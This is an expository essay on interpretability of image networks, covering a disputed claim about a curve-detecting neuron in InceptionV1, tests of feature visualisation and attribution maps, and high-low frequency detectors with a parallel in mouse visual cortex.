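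A harder problem is that the picture can only contain what the 3a neurons respond to, and the ones with large weights mostly respond to lines and small curves. The positive weights are also arranged in an arc. In a patch of gravel, for example, line detectors respond weakly at dozens of positions and in every direction. Multiplying by the weights keeps the fragments that happen to lie along the arc and point the right way, and shrinks most of the rest to almost nothing. A picture made from what remains could show an arc that comes partly from the weights, even though the gravel contains only scattered edges.

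A curve in a photograph doesn't have to be the outline of an object. Edges that line up along an arc by chance, as in gravel, could count as a subtle curve if the alignment is strong enough. But someone has to state how strong it must be without consulting the neuron. If "subtle curve" means any arrangement of edges that activates 3b:379, the neuron can't give a false alarm, and we learn nothing about the neuron or the person by calling the neuron a better detector.

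Three controls would help, and the team reported none of them for the disputed patches.

The simplest check is to make attribution pictures for images known to contain no curve, such as random noise and synthetic textures, choosing ones that activate the neuron about as much as the disputed patches do. If those pictures also show arcs, then an arc in an attribution picture is no evidence of a curve in the image. The team did make attribution pictures for patches from across the neuron's activation range, but those patches also came from photographs with no independent record of what they contained.

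Using new labellers would address the problem of afterimages. They should work in short sessions and see some patches twice, to measure how consistent each person is. They should also see the arc from the attribution picture and say whether they can now find it in the patch, because people often recognise a faint shape once they know where to look. People can also imagine a shape that isn't there, so half of the arcs should come from other patches. If labellers accept the wrong arcs as often as the right ones, the pictures aren't helping them find real curves.

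The third control is to shift the pieces of the alleged curve slightly out of line, leave everything else as it was, and measure the activation again. This is better than erasing the pieces, because erasing whatever the neuron responded to will lower its activation, whether or not it was a curve. If the activation falls sharply after the shift, the neuron depended on the alignment. If it hardly changes, the neuron was probably responding to the texture or the density of edges.

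### A test with planted curves

All of these controls use photographs in which nobody knows for certain whether there is a curve. Planting curves in the images avoids that problem. The following numbers are invented, but a researcher could run this design on 3b:379.

A program draws a faint arc into 200 patches and leaves 200 others blank. The neuron's threshold gives it a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent on the blank patches, the same as the people's. The neuron detects 85 per cent of the arcs and the people detect 60 per cent. The program then makes 200 decoys with the same short lines and texture as the arc patches, but with the lines out of alignment, and the neuron is tested on them at the same threshold.

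| Patches without a curve | Observer | Hits | False alarms | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Neuron | 170 of 200 (85%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 2.32 |
| Blank | People | 120 of 200 (60%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 1.53 |
| Decoys | Neuron | 170 of 200 (85%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 1.04 |
| Decoys | People | 120 of 200 (60%) | 24 of 200 (12%) | 1.43 |

The neuron is clearly better than people at telling curves from blank patches, but it fires on half of the decoys, and people are better at telling curves from those. The hits are the same in both comparisons, so the difference comes entirely from false alarms.

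With 200 patches of each kind, the people's lead in the second comparison would be borderline significant. Each $d'$ has a standard error of about 0.14, so the gap of 0.39 is a little under two standard errors of the difference. The fall in the neuron's score, from 2.32 to 1.04, is much too large to be chance.

Both scores would be correct, but they would support different claims. The first would support the claim that the neuron detects faint arcs on plain backgrounds better than people do. The remark about 3b:379 concerned cluttered photographs, so the decoys are the relevant comparison. They should include corners, nearly straight edges and rows of short perpendicular lines, which are already known to activate the neuron weakly.

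A real experiment produced a similar case. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) drew black lines on grey and asked whether the main outline was closed or open. Short open lines, called flankers, served as distractors. People got 88.39 per cent right. A ResNet-50, a standard image classifier further trained on this task, got 99.95 per cent. The program that drew the shapes provided ground truth, and the study measured a human baseline, so by those standards the network was a superhuman detector of closed outlines.

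The researchers then tested the network on 15 variations of the drawings without retraining it. It still worked on drawings with curved outlines, extra edges or missing flankers. But its accuracy fell almost to chance when they changed the width or colour of the lines, neither of which affects whether a shape is closed. People scored 90.52 per cent with white lines.

To look for other clues to the answer, the team trained a second network that could use only squares of 33 by 33 pixels, too small to follow an outline around. It still reached nearly 90 per cent accuracy. Every flanker in the training images had long edges, so a loose end on a short edge meant that the main outline was open. ResNet-50 still did well on images with short-edged flankers, where the restricted network failed, so it apparently didn't depend on this accidental clue, but what it did use is unknown.

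Funke and colleagues caution that failing on thicker lines doesn't prove the network lacks a concept of closure, since a system can have an ability and still fail to show it on unfamiliar images. But the network's 99.95 per cent score doesn't measure how well it detects closure in general. A planted-curve test of the curve neuron would therefore have to vary the thickness, contrast and background of the arcs as well as their presence.

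### How well people find faint contours

Cammarata's labels are a poor guide to what people can do, but researchers have good measurements of how well people detect contours that are hard to see. Many follow a design that David Field, Anthony Hayes and Robert Hess introduced in 1993. They filled displays with small striped patches, called Gabor elements. In some displays, a few elements lined up along a winding path and the rest had random orientations. In the others, the elements along the path were also turned at random, so no path was visible. People saw one display of each kind and had to choose the one with the visible path.

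This design deals with several of the problems above. The path's location is known from the program. The matched displays have the same density of elements, so crowding doesn't reveal which one contains the path. People have to pick one of the two, so a tendency to say yes doesn't improve their score. They could find the path when its direction changed by up to about 30 degrees from one element to the next, but became unreliable on sharper bends. A simple bank of oriented filters that can't link different orientations also finds straight paths, but it fails at much gentler bends than people do.

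An *ideal observer* makes the best possible use of the information in an image, so its performance is the upper limit for any detector. Researchers can calculate that limit when a program generates the curves from known probabilities. *Human and Ideal Observers for Detecting Image Curves* (2003) compared people with an ideal observer that used Bayesian inference to find the most probable curve, and found that people's performance approached the ideal. *Optimality of Human Contour Integration* (2012) used a similar benchmark. Its contours lay in either the left or the right half of a screen, hidden among distractors placed so that only the alignment of the edges revealed their location.

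No detector can outperform an ideal observer, which makes the best possible use of the information in an image. Where people already perform almost that well, a neuron can't be much better at detecting curves, so a large apparent advantage suggests that it is responding to something else. This limit is known only for artificial displays, because nobody has a complete statistical description of photographs. Neurons may have more room to outperform people on photographs.

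People are also good at using contours once they have found them. Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025), in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, broke the outlines of everyday objects into fragments and showed them to 50 people for a fifth of a second each. People chose from 12 categories, so guesses would be right about 8 per cent of the time. They still identified half of the objects when only 35 per cent of the fragments remained. Most of the more than 1,000 networks in the study scored barely above chance, although most could easily recognise complete outlines.

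The exceptions had far more training data. Training set size correlated with performance at 0.81, and GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, came close to the human level. InceptionV1 learned from ImageNet, which is small by comparison, so a network of its kind is less likely to beat people on broken or faint outlines. This isn't direct evidence about 3b:379, because Lonnqvist and colleagues tested whether networks can name an object, and a neuron could respond to a faint arc that the rest of the network doesn't use.

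The closest comparison is *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration* (Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez, 2025), which updated the 1993 design with displays of 256 striped elements, 12 of which formed the path. Each display had a partner that was identical except that those 12 elements pointed in random directions. The analysis covered 78 people, who judged paths at five levels of curvature. These participants did well on nearly straight paths and worse as the paths bent more.

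The researchers tested AlexNet on the same kind of display. They trained a linear classifier on each layer's activations to detect whether a path was present, so the unit under test was the classifier's output. When AlexNet had been trained only on ImageNet, its best layer gave 68 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A ResNet-50 reached 69 per cent. So a linear classifier could extract only modest information about these paths from ordinary photo-trained networks, even when it used a whole layer. After the researchers trained all of AlexNet further on about 5,000 path displays, accuracy rose to 94.3 per cent.

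They then checked whether the network was using a shortcut. The matched pairs had already ruled out reliance on the elements' positions alone. But elements on a path are also close together and point in similar directions, and the network could have been relying on that without following the path. The team checked this with the kind of removal test that the disputed patches need. They pushed each element sideways off the path by up to eight pixels, which disrupts the alignment but keeps the elements close together and pointing in similar directions. Accuracy fell steadily as the shift grew and was close to guessing at eight pixels.

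To compare the network with people on individual pairs of displays, Doshi and colleagues calculated a signal strength,

$$s = \frac{r_{\text{present}} - r_{\text{absent}}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

where each $r$ is the activation of the "contour present" output for one display of the pair. The network that had trained on a wide range of curvatures detected paths better than people did, especially the most strongly bent ones. Its signal strength correlated only weakly with the share of people who got each pair right, at 0.19. A network that had trained only on gentle bends of 20 degrees matched people far better. It correlated with them at 0.77, close to the limit of 0.79 set by the consistency of the human data, and its accuracy dropped on sharper bends as theirs did.

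The network with the wide training range is a credible case of superhuman detection. The program supplied the ground truth, people answered the same question about the same displays, and the decoys differed only in alignment. But the detector had practised on thousands of these displays and the people hadn't, so some of its advantage may come from practice. It also isn't a neuron that learned the ability from photographs, as 3b:379 is supposed to have done. Testing 3b:379 the same way would require paths short enough to fit inside the patch it responds to, without training the network further.

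## How far attribution maps and feature visualisations can be trusted

The remark that 3b:379 detected curves its labeller had missed rests on pictures made with attribution and feature visualisation. Either tool can produce a convincing picture that is wrong, so the best tests use cases where researchers already know the answer. The last layer of InceptionV1 is such a case for feature visualisation, because each neuron there stands for one known category.

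### Visualisations and photographs inside the network

If a visualisation of the "cat" unit explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same earlier units as photographs of cats do. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Don't trust your eyes*. They picked ten categories at random, made ten visualisations for each, and recorded the activations in every layer. They compared pairs of images using Spearman's rank correlation, which is high when a layer's units have roughly the same order, from most to least active, for both images.

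They then rescaled the correlations for each layer, which amounts to

$$s = \frac{r_{\text{vis}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}$$

where $r_{\text{vis}}$ compares visualisations with photographs of the same category, $r_{\text{same}}$ compares photographs within a category, and $r_{\text{diff}}$ compares photographs from different categories. A score of 1 means that a cat visualisation is as close to a cat photograph as another cat photograph would be. A score of 0 means that it is no closer than a photograph of an aeroplane. If the three correlations in some layer were 0.21, 0.30 and 0.20, the score would be 0.1.

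The scores were close to 0 for roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same result.

Visualisations look nothing like photographs, and a network may process any unfamiliar image oddly. After a reviewer raised this objection, the team recalculated the two baselines with photographs from outside ImageNet, including a set called NINCO that contains only objects belonging to none of ImageNet's categories. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same kind of object within these sets still resembled each other more than the visualisations resembled ImageNet photographs, so ordinary unfamiliarity doesn't explain the result.

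Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation doesn't explain how networks process natural images. That is a broad conclusion to draw from ten categories in the last layer of one network, but the result is a serious problem for visualisations of late units. The implications for 3b:379 are less clear. That neuron has only a few layers below it, so there are fewer places where a visualisation could be processed differently from a natural image, and its responses to drawn arcs are evidence that doesn't depend on the optimiser.

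A visualisation can also mislead even if it passes the check. The researchers describe a unit that responds to grass in a network whose training photographs all show cows on grass. If the visualisation showed a realistic cow on grass, it would activate the same earlier units as the photographs do, so the check would not reveal that the cow was irrelevant.

### What a peak leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a theorem about how little the image at a unit's peak tells us about its response to other images.

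Suppose a series of drawings runs from a straight line to a full arc, and two units both respond least to the line (0) and most to the arc (1). At the halfway drawing, unit A's response is 0.01 and unit B's is 0.99. Both units have the same visualisation, the full arc. For someone who has seen only that picture, the best guess at either unit's response to the halfway drawing is 0.5, which is off by 0.49 for both.

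The theorem generalises this. Let $D$ be any rule that predicts a unit's activations from its highest and lowest points. For every unit $f$, there is another unit $f'$ with the same highest and lowest points for which

$$\max_x |f'(x) - D(x)| \;\geq\; \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}$$

A visualisation alone can't guarantee a better prediction of a unit's activation than always guessing the midpoint of its range, which ignores what the picture shows and keeps the error to at most half the range. It also can't guarantee a correct prediction of whether a new image will bring the unit closer to its maximum or its minimum.

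Extra knowledge about the unit could help, but most of the candidates that the researchers tried weren't enough. It doesn't help to know that the unit belongs to a trained neural network, that it is built from straight-line pieces, or that its activation only ever rises as pixel values rise. These do help:

- If the activation can change only slowly from one image to a similar one, and we know the limit, we can tell whether a new image is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The limit has to be tight.
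- If the unit is a convex function, the guaranteed worst error falls from half the range to possibly a quarter. That is still too much for accurate prediction.
- If the unit is constant, or a straight-line function of a single input, the two extreme points determine it completely. No unit that looks at a whole image patch is that simple.

The theorem covers the worst case, and the researchers leave open how often training produces pairs of units like A and B. It also assumes that we know nothing else about the unit, but Cammarata's team measured 3b:379's responses to intermediate drawings and later read its weights. Those experiments reveal much about the unit that its peak does not, but less about its weak responses to cluttered patches, which are the ones in dispute.

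Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can change its visualisations almost at will while hardly affecting its behaviour on natural images.

A defender of the method can reply that a visualisation still shows one sufficient cause of firing, since anyone can feed the picture back into the network and confirm that the unit responds. Unit 3b:379, for example, can fire without a photograph of a clock. Neither the theorem nor the check on the last layer contradicts this. But there may be other sufficient causes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert themselves wrote in 2017 that visualisation alone would never give a completely satisfactory understanding. Both camps give much the same practical advice, which is to look at dataset examples as well. Geirhos and colleagues add that visualisations are suitable for exploring what a unit might do, but not for confirming it.

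### Whether people can predict a unit's response

Another way to test an explanation is to see whether it helps people predict what the unit will do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, expresses this as a difference between two probabilities:

$$\text{utility} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{with explanation}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

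Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran a test of this kind on channels in InceptionV1. People saw reference images that activated a channel very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. Without reference images, they did little better than guessing. Visualisations raised their accuracy to 82 per cent, but natural photographs, included only as a baseline, raised it to 92 per cent. People also answered faster and more confidently with the photographs. Experience with neural networks made no significant difference.

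The task was deliberately easy, because the two photographs came from opposite extremes of the channel's activations. It also didn't test whether visualisation separates a cause from its correlates, which is the main advantage people claim for it. Someone who wrongly thinks a dog-face unit detects dogs' eyes will still pick the right photograph, since eyes and faces appear together.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed their follow-up, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, to address that problem. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a plain square covering a different part. One square was where it reduced the activation most, and the other where it reduced it least. People were asked to choose the copy that still activated the channel more. Each of the 323 participants, recruited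 online, saw only one kind of reference image, or none.

Without reference images, people were right 60 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose to about 67 per cent with visualisations, and was practically the same with natural photographs or a mixture of the two. Someone who knew nothing about the channel could have scored 63 per cent by always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered. The visualisations therefore raised accuracy by about seven points, but had no measurable advantage over photographs in helping people separate causes from correlates. The squares were large and all the same size, so the test could miss finer understanding. Still, the two researchers who designed the task did only slightly better than the public.

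*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) is the largest of these studies. It again used the choice between two photographs, and collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine networks. Natural examples helped participants more than visualisations did in every network, and with them participants were right around 80 per cent of the time. Newer and larger networks were no easier to predict than InceptionV1.

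The researchers then made the task slightly harder for two networks. The reference images stayed the same, but the photographs to be judged now came from around the 99th percentile of activations and a comparable point near the bottom, rather than from the two extremes. Accuracy dropped sharply with natural examples and almost to chance with visualisations, which the researchers tested on only one of the two networks. Units that had been easy to predict at the extremes were not always easy to predict in this harder version.

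This is probably the most relevant result for the disputed curve patches. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates a unit more strongly than 99 in 100 other photographs do, and 3b:379 activates above zero for about 11 in 100 patches. If people can't predict strong but not extreme responses from the usual pictures, those pictures are poor evidence about what causes weak responses.

But people may predict a unit's responses poorly either because the pictures explain it badly or because it responds to something people can't see, however good the pictures are. Borowski and colleagues mention the second possibility themselves. These experiments can't distinguish the two, because they measure whether people can predict the unit's responses and include no independent record of the feature it responds to.

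### Units catalogued as object detectors

Natural examples did better than visualisations in these studies, but people have also read too much into them. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) reported that a network trained only to recognise scenes had developed reliable object detectors without any object labels. Researchers later catalogued such units in other networks, including a group of supposed bus detectors in a late layer of InceptionV1.

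Gale and colleagues, whose monarch neuron had looked selective in its top 60 images, measured 15 of these bus units on many more images. Each unit responded to at least 97 per cent of the photographs with a bus, but also to between 72 and 97 per cent of those without one. Unit 828, one of the best, responded to every bus photograph and to 73 per cent of the others.

| | Unit 828 | Range over the 15 units |
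|---|---|---|
| Bus photographs with any activation | 100% | 98–100% |
| Other photographs with any activation | 73% | 72–97% |
| Average activation, bus photographs | 109 | 35–126 |
| Average activation, other photographs | 18 | 12–26 |
| Precision | 0.45 | 0.00–0.58 |

Precision here is the share of buses among a unit's most activating images. The highest precision, 0.58, is below the 0.75 that the monarch neuron easily exceeded. For 12 of the 15 units, a catalogue page with four example pictures still included at least one bus, so a few pictures can establish little about what a unit detects.

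The units carry some information about buses. Their average activation was two to six times higher for bus photographs, and any activation at all is a low bar for a channel that covers many positions. But calling them "bus detectors" implies much more, and a researcher who trusted the name might take a response to a photograph without a visible bus as a sign that people had overlooked one.

### Tests of attribution maps

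Many attribution methods produce heatmaps that seem right because they highlight the object a person would point to. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested whether these maps depended on the network at all.

Their first check replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, all at once, progressively from layer to layer, or in a single layer. The map should then change. For example, if a network computes $f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, the sensitivity of its output to the two inputs is $(w_1, w_2)$, so new weights give a new map. The second check trains a network on data with shuffled labels, so that it can't learn any real relationship between the inputs and their categories, and compares its maps with those of a properly trained network.

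According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods fully passed tests of whether their maps reflect what the network has learned. For a handwritten zero, most methods gave similar-looking maps whether or not the training labels had been meaningful. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) names guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM among the methods whose maps hardly depended on what the network had learned. Such a map may follow the outlines in the picture, which people then take for the network's reasons.

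*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result of the random-weight check depends on the images, which makes the verdict on particular methods less secure than it first appeared. When a picture contains a single object on a plain background, a good map and a useless one may both highlight that object. In the paper's experiment, each picture contained two objects, and one network was trained to name the first and another to name the second. The maps highlighted the object each network was trained to name and looked different from the maps of a network with random weights. Guided backpropagation passed this version, so its maps can be informative about which of two separate objects a network used, even if it failed the original check.

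These checks catch attribution maps that depend on the image but too little on the network. The maps of the disputed curve patches may have the opposite fault, since the arc they show could come mostly from 3b:379's weights rather than from the patch. Passing the random-weight check wouldn't rule this out.

A more direct test is to plant the cause of a network's answer in advance. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) deliberately trained networks to make mistakes. In one case, they pasted a 64-by-64-pixel smiley face into a small share of the training images and labelled those images "bullfrog". Adding the face to a new image then made the network answer "bullfrog" 95.8 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore knew both the cause of the answer and its location in the image.

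They gave 16 attribution tools images that contained such patches and measured how well each map correlated with the patch's location. Most struggled to beat an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines and has no access to the network. This is a strong result because the conditions favoured the tools. A person looking for an unknown fault wouldn't normally have images that contain it, or know which ones do. The score penalises a map that highlights only part of the patch, and the network may well have relied on only part of it, but that seems unlikely to account for so many failures.

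Casper and colleagues also tested seven tools that synthesise images, including four versions of feature visualisation. People saw the synthesised images and had to pick the planted feature from eight options. These tools had the advantage of not needing any images that contained the feature, but they left much room for improvement. The most successful tool, which builds adversarial patches with an image generator, outperformed all four versions of feature visualisation.

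### The tests since 2025

Researchers more often evaluate attribution maps without planted features. A common test removes the pixels that a map ranks highest and measures how far the network's score falls. The removed pixels must be replaced with something, such as black, blur or an invented background. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the choice of replacement strongly affects which attribution method scores best on this test.

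Attribution maps can also be scored in several ways, which measure different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes the drop in output after removing the most important parts from the drop when only those parts remain. If a unit fires whenever it sees at least one wheel, and a picture shows two, removing the front wheel changes nothing, so by the first score that wheel is unimportant. Keeping only the front wheel also changes nothing, so by the second score it explains everything. A third score checks whether the contributions add up to the change in the network's output, but some methods pass automatically because they are built to add up. *NObSP* (2026) concludes that no single measure is neutral between families of methods, so it reports several.

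A map with good scores may still not help people. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) compared three of these scores with how much the maps helped people, and found that all three were poor predictors. The maps helped on two datasets, but on ImageNet no method was better than having no map. The regions that a method highlighted for one ImageNet category looked much like those it highlighted for the other, which may be why the maps didn't help.

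Some work on feature visualisation tries to make the images look more natural. *VITAL* (2025) matches the statistics of a synthesised image to those of real images, and its results get worse as more unrelated images are mixed into the reference set. Matching statistics this way may well bring the network's internal responses to visualisations closer to its responses to photographs, as Geirhos and colleagues wanted. It could also reintroduce things that often appear alongside what the unit detects, as a strong penalty for unnatural images can.

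*Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) tested dataset examples by joining crops meant to show the six main concepts behind a category into one image and feeding it back to the network. If the crops contained what the network relied on, it should have classified the image as that category, but it failed to do so for 437 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Even a success could be weak evidence when the crops come from photographs of that category, so the researchers repeated the test with crops from images that the network had classified as something else. The results were somewhat worse, but a success in this version is stronger evidence.

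The more promising approach is to form a hypothesis from these pictures and then test it by changing the image. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a system that does both automatically. It first retrieves the 15 ImageNet images that score highest, then uses an image-editing model to alter one aspect of a picture and measures whether the score changes. For the unit that seems to respond to birds, that would mean removing the branch and leaving the bird. But an editing model can also make unintended changes, and these might cause a drop in the score. Drawn stimuli are still safer for features that are simple enough to draw, such as curves.

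## High-low frequency detectors: a feature nobody was looking for

Cammarata was looking for curves when he labelled his patches, and he may have missed some. People can also overlook a visual property because they have never thought to look for it. In layer mixed3a of InceptionV1, just below the curve neurons, researchers found fifteen neurons that respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other. Olah and colleagues hadn't anticipated such a feature, and these neurons confused them at first. The property is easy to see once someone points it out. In a close-up of a hummingbird, for example, the feathers are crisp and the background is blurred.

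In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) named the neurons after *spatial frequency*, which is how often a pattern repeats over a given distance. Tightly woven cloth has a high spatial frequency, and a soft shadow has a low one.

### Why they aren't boundary detectors

The team began with feature visualisation, adding the diversity term that had produced only curves when used on the curve neurons. The images varied, but each had a fine pattern on one side and a coarse pattern on the other.

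They then looked at the photographs that activated one of the neurons, 3a:136, most strongly. Many showed a sharp, highly textured object, such as the lattice of a microphone or the rubber dots on a laptop's pointing stick, in front of a blurred background. These photographs alone would also fit a neuron that detects the boundaries of objects. But 3a:136 also fired where the brushed metal of an MP3 player met its shiny screen, and at the text of a watermark. The metal and the screen belong to the same object, and a watermark isn't part of the scene. The researchers concluded that the neurons respond to the change in frequency, whether or not an object ends there.

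Brushed metal and a screen also differ in brightness and material, so the photographs leave some doubt. Drawn images remove most of that doubt because they contain no objects. The team generated images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, rotated them, and varied the ratio between the two frequencies. Each neuron responded to a limited range of orientations, and the family covered the full circle, as the curve neurons do.

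There is less evidence about the detectors' weak responses. The photographs were the ones that activated them most strongly, and the monarch neuron showed how selective a unit can look in such a set. Cammarata labelled a sample from every level of activation for 3b:379, but Schubert and colleagues didn't report one for these detectors.

### How the network builds and uses them

The weights suggest that a high-low frequency detector gets its preferred orientation from the spatial arrangement of earlier neurons that have none, rather than from earlier neurons that already have one. The strongest inputs to neuron 3a:110 fall mostly into two groups. One group excites it from the left and inhibits it from the right, and the other does the reverse. The same two groups supply all the high-low frequency detectors.

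To isolate the groups, the team used a form of *non-negative matrix factorisation*, which approximates a large table of weights with a few simple patterns:

$$W_d(n,p) \approx h(n)\,s_d(p) + l(n)\,t_d(p)$$

$W_d(n,p)$ is the weight from earlier neuron $n$, at position $p$, to detector $d$. The non-negative lists $h$ and $l$ give each earlier neuron's share in the two groups and are the same for every detector. The maps $s_d$ and $t_d$ vary by detector and give the positions where each group excites or inhibits it.

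A two-term factorisation produces two groups from any table of weights, so the researchers had to check what the groups respond to. They drew single-frequency patterns and rotated them. One group responded to fine patterns and the other to coarse ones, mostly regardless of rotation.

The two maps are close to mirror images, with $t_d \approx -s_d$. If $H(p)$ and $L(p)$ are the responses of the fine and coarse groups at position $p$, then, leaving out any constant, the detector's activation is roughly

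$$a_d \approx \max\Big(0,\; \sum_p s_d(p)\,\big[H(p) - L(p)\big]\Big)$$

Suppose a detector has two positions, where $s_d$ is +1 on the left and −1 on the right. Fine texture on the left and coarse on the right gives $H - L$ values of 1 and −1, so the sum is 1 + 1 = 2. Swapping the sides gives −2, which the cut-off turns into zero. Fine texture on both sides gives 1 − 1 = 0. The detector therefore ignores uniform texture and responds only when the texture changes from fine on the left to coarse on the right.

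This account is a simplification. The fine group also responds slightly to bright green and magenta, which may be why those colours appear on the fine side of the visualisations. InceptionV1 passes the connections between these two layers through a small number of channels, which could make the groups look cleaner than they otherwise would. This bottleneck probably isn't the whole explanation, because the team found similar groups in networks without it.

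In the next layer, mixed3b, the researchers ranked neurons by the overall strength of their connections to the fifteen detectors. Eight of the top 20 help to detect boundaries. One of them, 3b:345, responds to vertical boundaries and is strongly excited by detectors that respond to a change in texture across a vertical line, whichever side is finer. It combines this input with information about edges, colour contrasts and the ends of lines. Some later neurons connect to the detectors with negative weights, so a change in texture reduces their response to an object that should be continuous there.

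These connections suggest why training produced the detectors, since a change in texture is evidence of a boundary between two things. But the connections don't make them boundary detectors, just as a classifier's use of a grass unit to recognize cows doesn't make that unit a cow detector.

### What recurrence in other networks proves

Schubert and colleagues found similar families of detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50. Each family is made up of individual neurons that together cover the full range of orientations. In these networks and in InceptionV1, the detectors lie between 29 and 33 per cent of the way through the layers. The researchers also found a few candidates in a version of AlexNet trained on Places scenes instead of ImageNet.

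In 2020, Olah and colleagues described their evidence for recurrence as anecdotal and cautioned that two units in different networks can have highly correlated activations but detect different things, such as fur in one network and a dog's body in the other. When Schubert's team factorised the connection weights in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, they again found a fine group and a coarse group with nearly mirror-image maps. Unrelated detectors are unlikely to share this internal construction.

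*Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) adds some support from directions in activation space, which it found using probes, small classifiers trained on a layer's activations. Probes for high-low frequency patterns worked best at intermediate layers and less well at the earliest and latest ones, while probes for snakes kept improving with depth. The high-low frequency result fits the location of the neurons, although a probe can use any information that separates its training examples.

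The detectors recur across networks, so they are unlikely to be an accident of one network's design or random starting weights. But the networks all learned from photographs, so the detectors could reflect how cameras work. Photographers usually focus on their subject, and a lens blurs things at other distances. Fine texture next to coarse texture may therefore mark the edge of an object much more reliably in photographs than in the world. Olah and colleagues thought the detectors would be especially useful when the background is out of focus.

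Traces of the camera recur across networks. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 networks that turn images into lists of numbers. They trained a linear classifier on those numbers to predict how each picture had been taken or processed. For networks trained to match images with text, the classifier could identify which of six levels of JPEG compression had been used with more than 80 per cent accuracy. The researchers also covered the central 95 per cent of each photograph to stop the classifier from guessing the camera from the subject. For every image-and-text network, the classifier still identified the camera's manufacturer more than 20 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for guessing at random among nine manufacturers.

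Many of these traces are too subtle for people to see, and they are unrelated to what a picture shows. They were weaker in other kinds of network. Ramos and colleagues suspect this is because those networks trained on more heavily altered copies of their images. So a property can recur across many networks without being useful.

For the high-low frequency detectors, this objection affects only one of the two questions that the word "spurious" covers. A blurred background has a lower spatial frequency than a sharp feather, so the neurons detect what they appear to detect. But the inference from a change in frequency to the edge of an object might depend on photography. One could test this by training the same networks on rendered scenes with everything in focus and checking whether the detectors still appear, or by looking for them in a visual system that didn't learn from photographs.

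### Two-part neurons in the mouse

Olah and colleagues had suggested that artificial networks might predict features that biologists could then find in animals. Some neuroscientists had proposed high-low frequency detectors to them as a candidate. Six years later, Ding, Tran and colleagues reported something close to this in mice in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026).

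Textbooks describe two main kinds of neuron in the first stage of the visual cortex. As the University of Göttingen's *How mice see* (2026) explains, *simple cells* respond to an edge between light and dark at a particular position, and *complex cells* respond to such an edge wherever it falls within their area. Ding and colleagues wanted to find out what else a neuron might tolerate without choosing the answer in advance. They used a procedure called an *inception loop*:

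1. On the first day, they showed awake mice 5,100 photographs from ImageNet, for half a second each, and recorded thousands of neurons at once.
2. Overnight, they trained convolutional networks to predict each neuron's response. On photographs the networks hadn't seen, the median correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.71 after correction for noise, across 33,714 neurons in 14 mice.
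3. They used the model to synthesise the image that should excite a neuron most. They then synthesised 20 more images that differed from each other as much as possible while still giving at least 85 per cent of that response in the model.
4. On the second day, they showed the synthesised images to the same mice and recorded the same neurons.

Across 500 neurons in eight mice, the varied images produced on average 75 per cent of the response to the best image, somewhat below the 85 per cent the model had predicted. As a control, the team made random changes to the best image. These altered images were closer to it, pixel by pixel, than the varied ones, but produced only 55 per cent as much response as the varied images. The model had therefore found the particular changes each neuron tolerates.

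For many neurons, the varied images had two parts. One part always showed the same pattern, while the other showed a texture whose position could shift freely. The researchers built new images with this structure, and these drove the neurons 86 per cent as strongly as the original varied images did. Images that filled the neuron's whole area with shifting texture reached only 31 per cent.

In the model's images, 77 per cent of neurons preferred a higher spatial frequency in the shifting part than in the fixed part, and about 5 per cent preferred the opposite. Ding and colleagues then took the outlines of birds from photographs and filled the bird and the background with striped patterns. For 99 per cent of the modelled neurons, the part of these images that produced the strongest response contained a boundary. The two sides differed in frequency alone for 39 per cent of neurons, in stripe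 orientation alone for 22 per cent, and in both for 38 per cent. The team ran these boundary tests only in the model, so they are weaker evidence than the responses recorded from the animals.

Ding and colleagues note the close parallel with high-low frequency detectors, though the match isn't exact. The mouse neurons need a specific pattern in the fixed part and prefer a specific texture in the other, whereas InceptionV1's detectors combine general groups for fine and coarse texture. The mouse researchers may have known about the detectors, since Olah and colleagues had thanked Sophia Sanborn, later a co-author of the mouse study, for discussing links between their work and neuroscience. But the search looked only for varied images that excite a neuron, so knowing about the detectors could hardly have put a frequency difference into the result.

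The mouse result makes a purely photographic explanation much less likely. Mice don't learn to see from photographs, so photographers' habits can't explain why their neurons responded to the synthesised images. Blur may still have something to do with it, since eyes have lenses too. Spatial frequency is probably a useful cue to where one thing ends and another begins.

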